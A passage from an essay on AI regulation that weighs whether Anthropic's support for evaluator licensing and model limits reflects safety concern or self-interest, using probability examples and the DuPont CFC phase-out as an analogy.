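Sacks also objected to an approval process that would replace product liability, the law that lets people sue over harm from a product. Amodei largely answers this in his November essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a company should be liable for harm even if it has followed the AI rules. Amodei does not think lawsuits alone are enough. He fears an attack that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and courts can't make a company pay more than it has and usually act only after the harm is done.

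The charge is stronger when applied to the choice of evaluators. Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example of a suitable evaluator. Sacks called it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to anger a company that chose it and can replace it. Licensing helps only if the government, rather than the AI company, decides who is independent enough.

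### How to tell concern from self-interest

An action is good evidence that a company is concerned about safety only if a company that cared solely about profit would be unlikely to take it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be worried about safety or interested only in profit. If 90 percent of worried companies and 60 percent of profit-seeking ones would publish an essay calling for limits, the essay raises the chance that this one is worried from 50 to 60 percent. If half of the worried companies but only 5 percent of the others would accept a one-year delay, accepting it would raise the chance from 50 to 91 percent. Accepting a six-week delay would raise it to somewhere between 60 and 91 percent.

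A company's private requests can be more informative than its public statements, which is why the leaked bill damaged Anthropic's reputation. The next versions of the bill and Anthropic's lobbying on the FRONTIER Act will show whether the company wants the stronger rules Amodei described in November.

Another test is what companies do when the threat of regulation fades. DuPont almost stopped its research on substitutes after Reagan's election. If Congress loses interest in AI and Anthropic keeps its evaluators and lengthens its 14-day wait anyway, fear of a harsher law will be a poor explanation for the company's support for limits.

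Another useful test is whether the companies support limits that are easy to check and would burden the companies themselves. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure computing power more easily than safety, much as they could count pounds of CFCs. Amodei puts more emphasis on blocking models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities, which takes more judgment. He may have good technical reasons, but his approach leaves companies more room to argue.

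None of these tests can fully separate the two motives. The Hugging Face breach, like the ozone findings of March 1988, gave companies both at once, because it showed a real danger and angered Congress.

### Can a rule be sound if its backers profit?

A rule has the same effects whatever its supporters hope to gain. DuPont expected to make money from CFC substitutes, and ending CFC production still protected the ozone layer. Independent testing of frontier models could likewise prevent a disaster even if Anthropic supported it partly to burden smaller rivals.

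The backers' motives show which details of a law need the most attention. Suppose two AI laws would prevent the same amount of harm, but one would cost small companies $300 million a year and the other, which exempts them, would cost them $20 million. If the large companies lobby for the first, lawmakers should pass the second. They shouldn't give up the safety benefit just because the large companies want it too.

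Congress treated DuPont in roughly this way in 1990, when it passed a law that phased out CFCs but also limited HCFCs over the company's objections.
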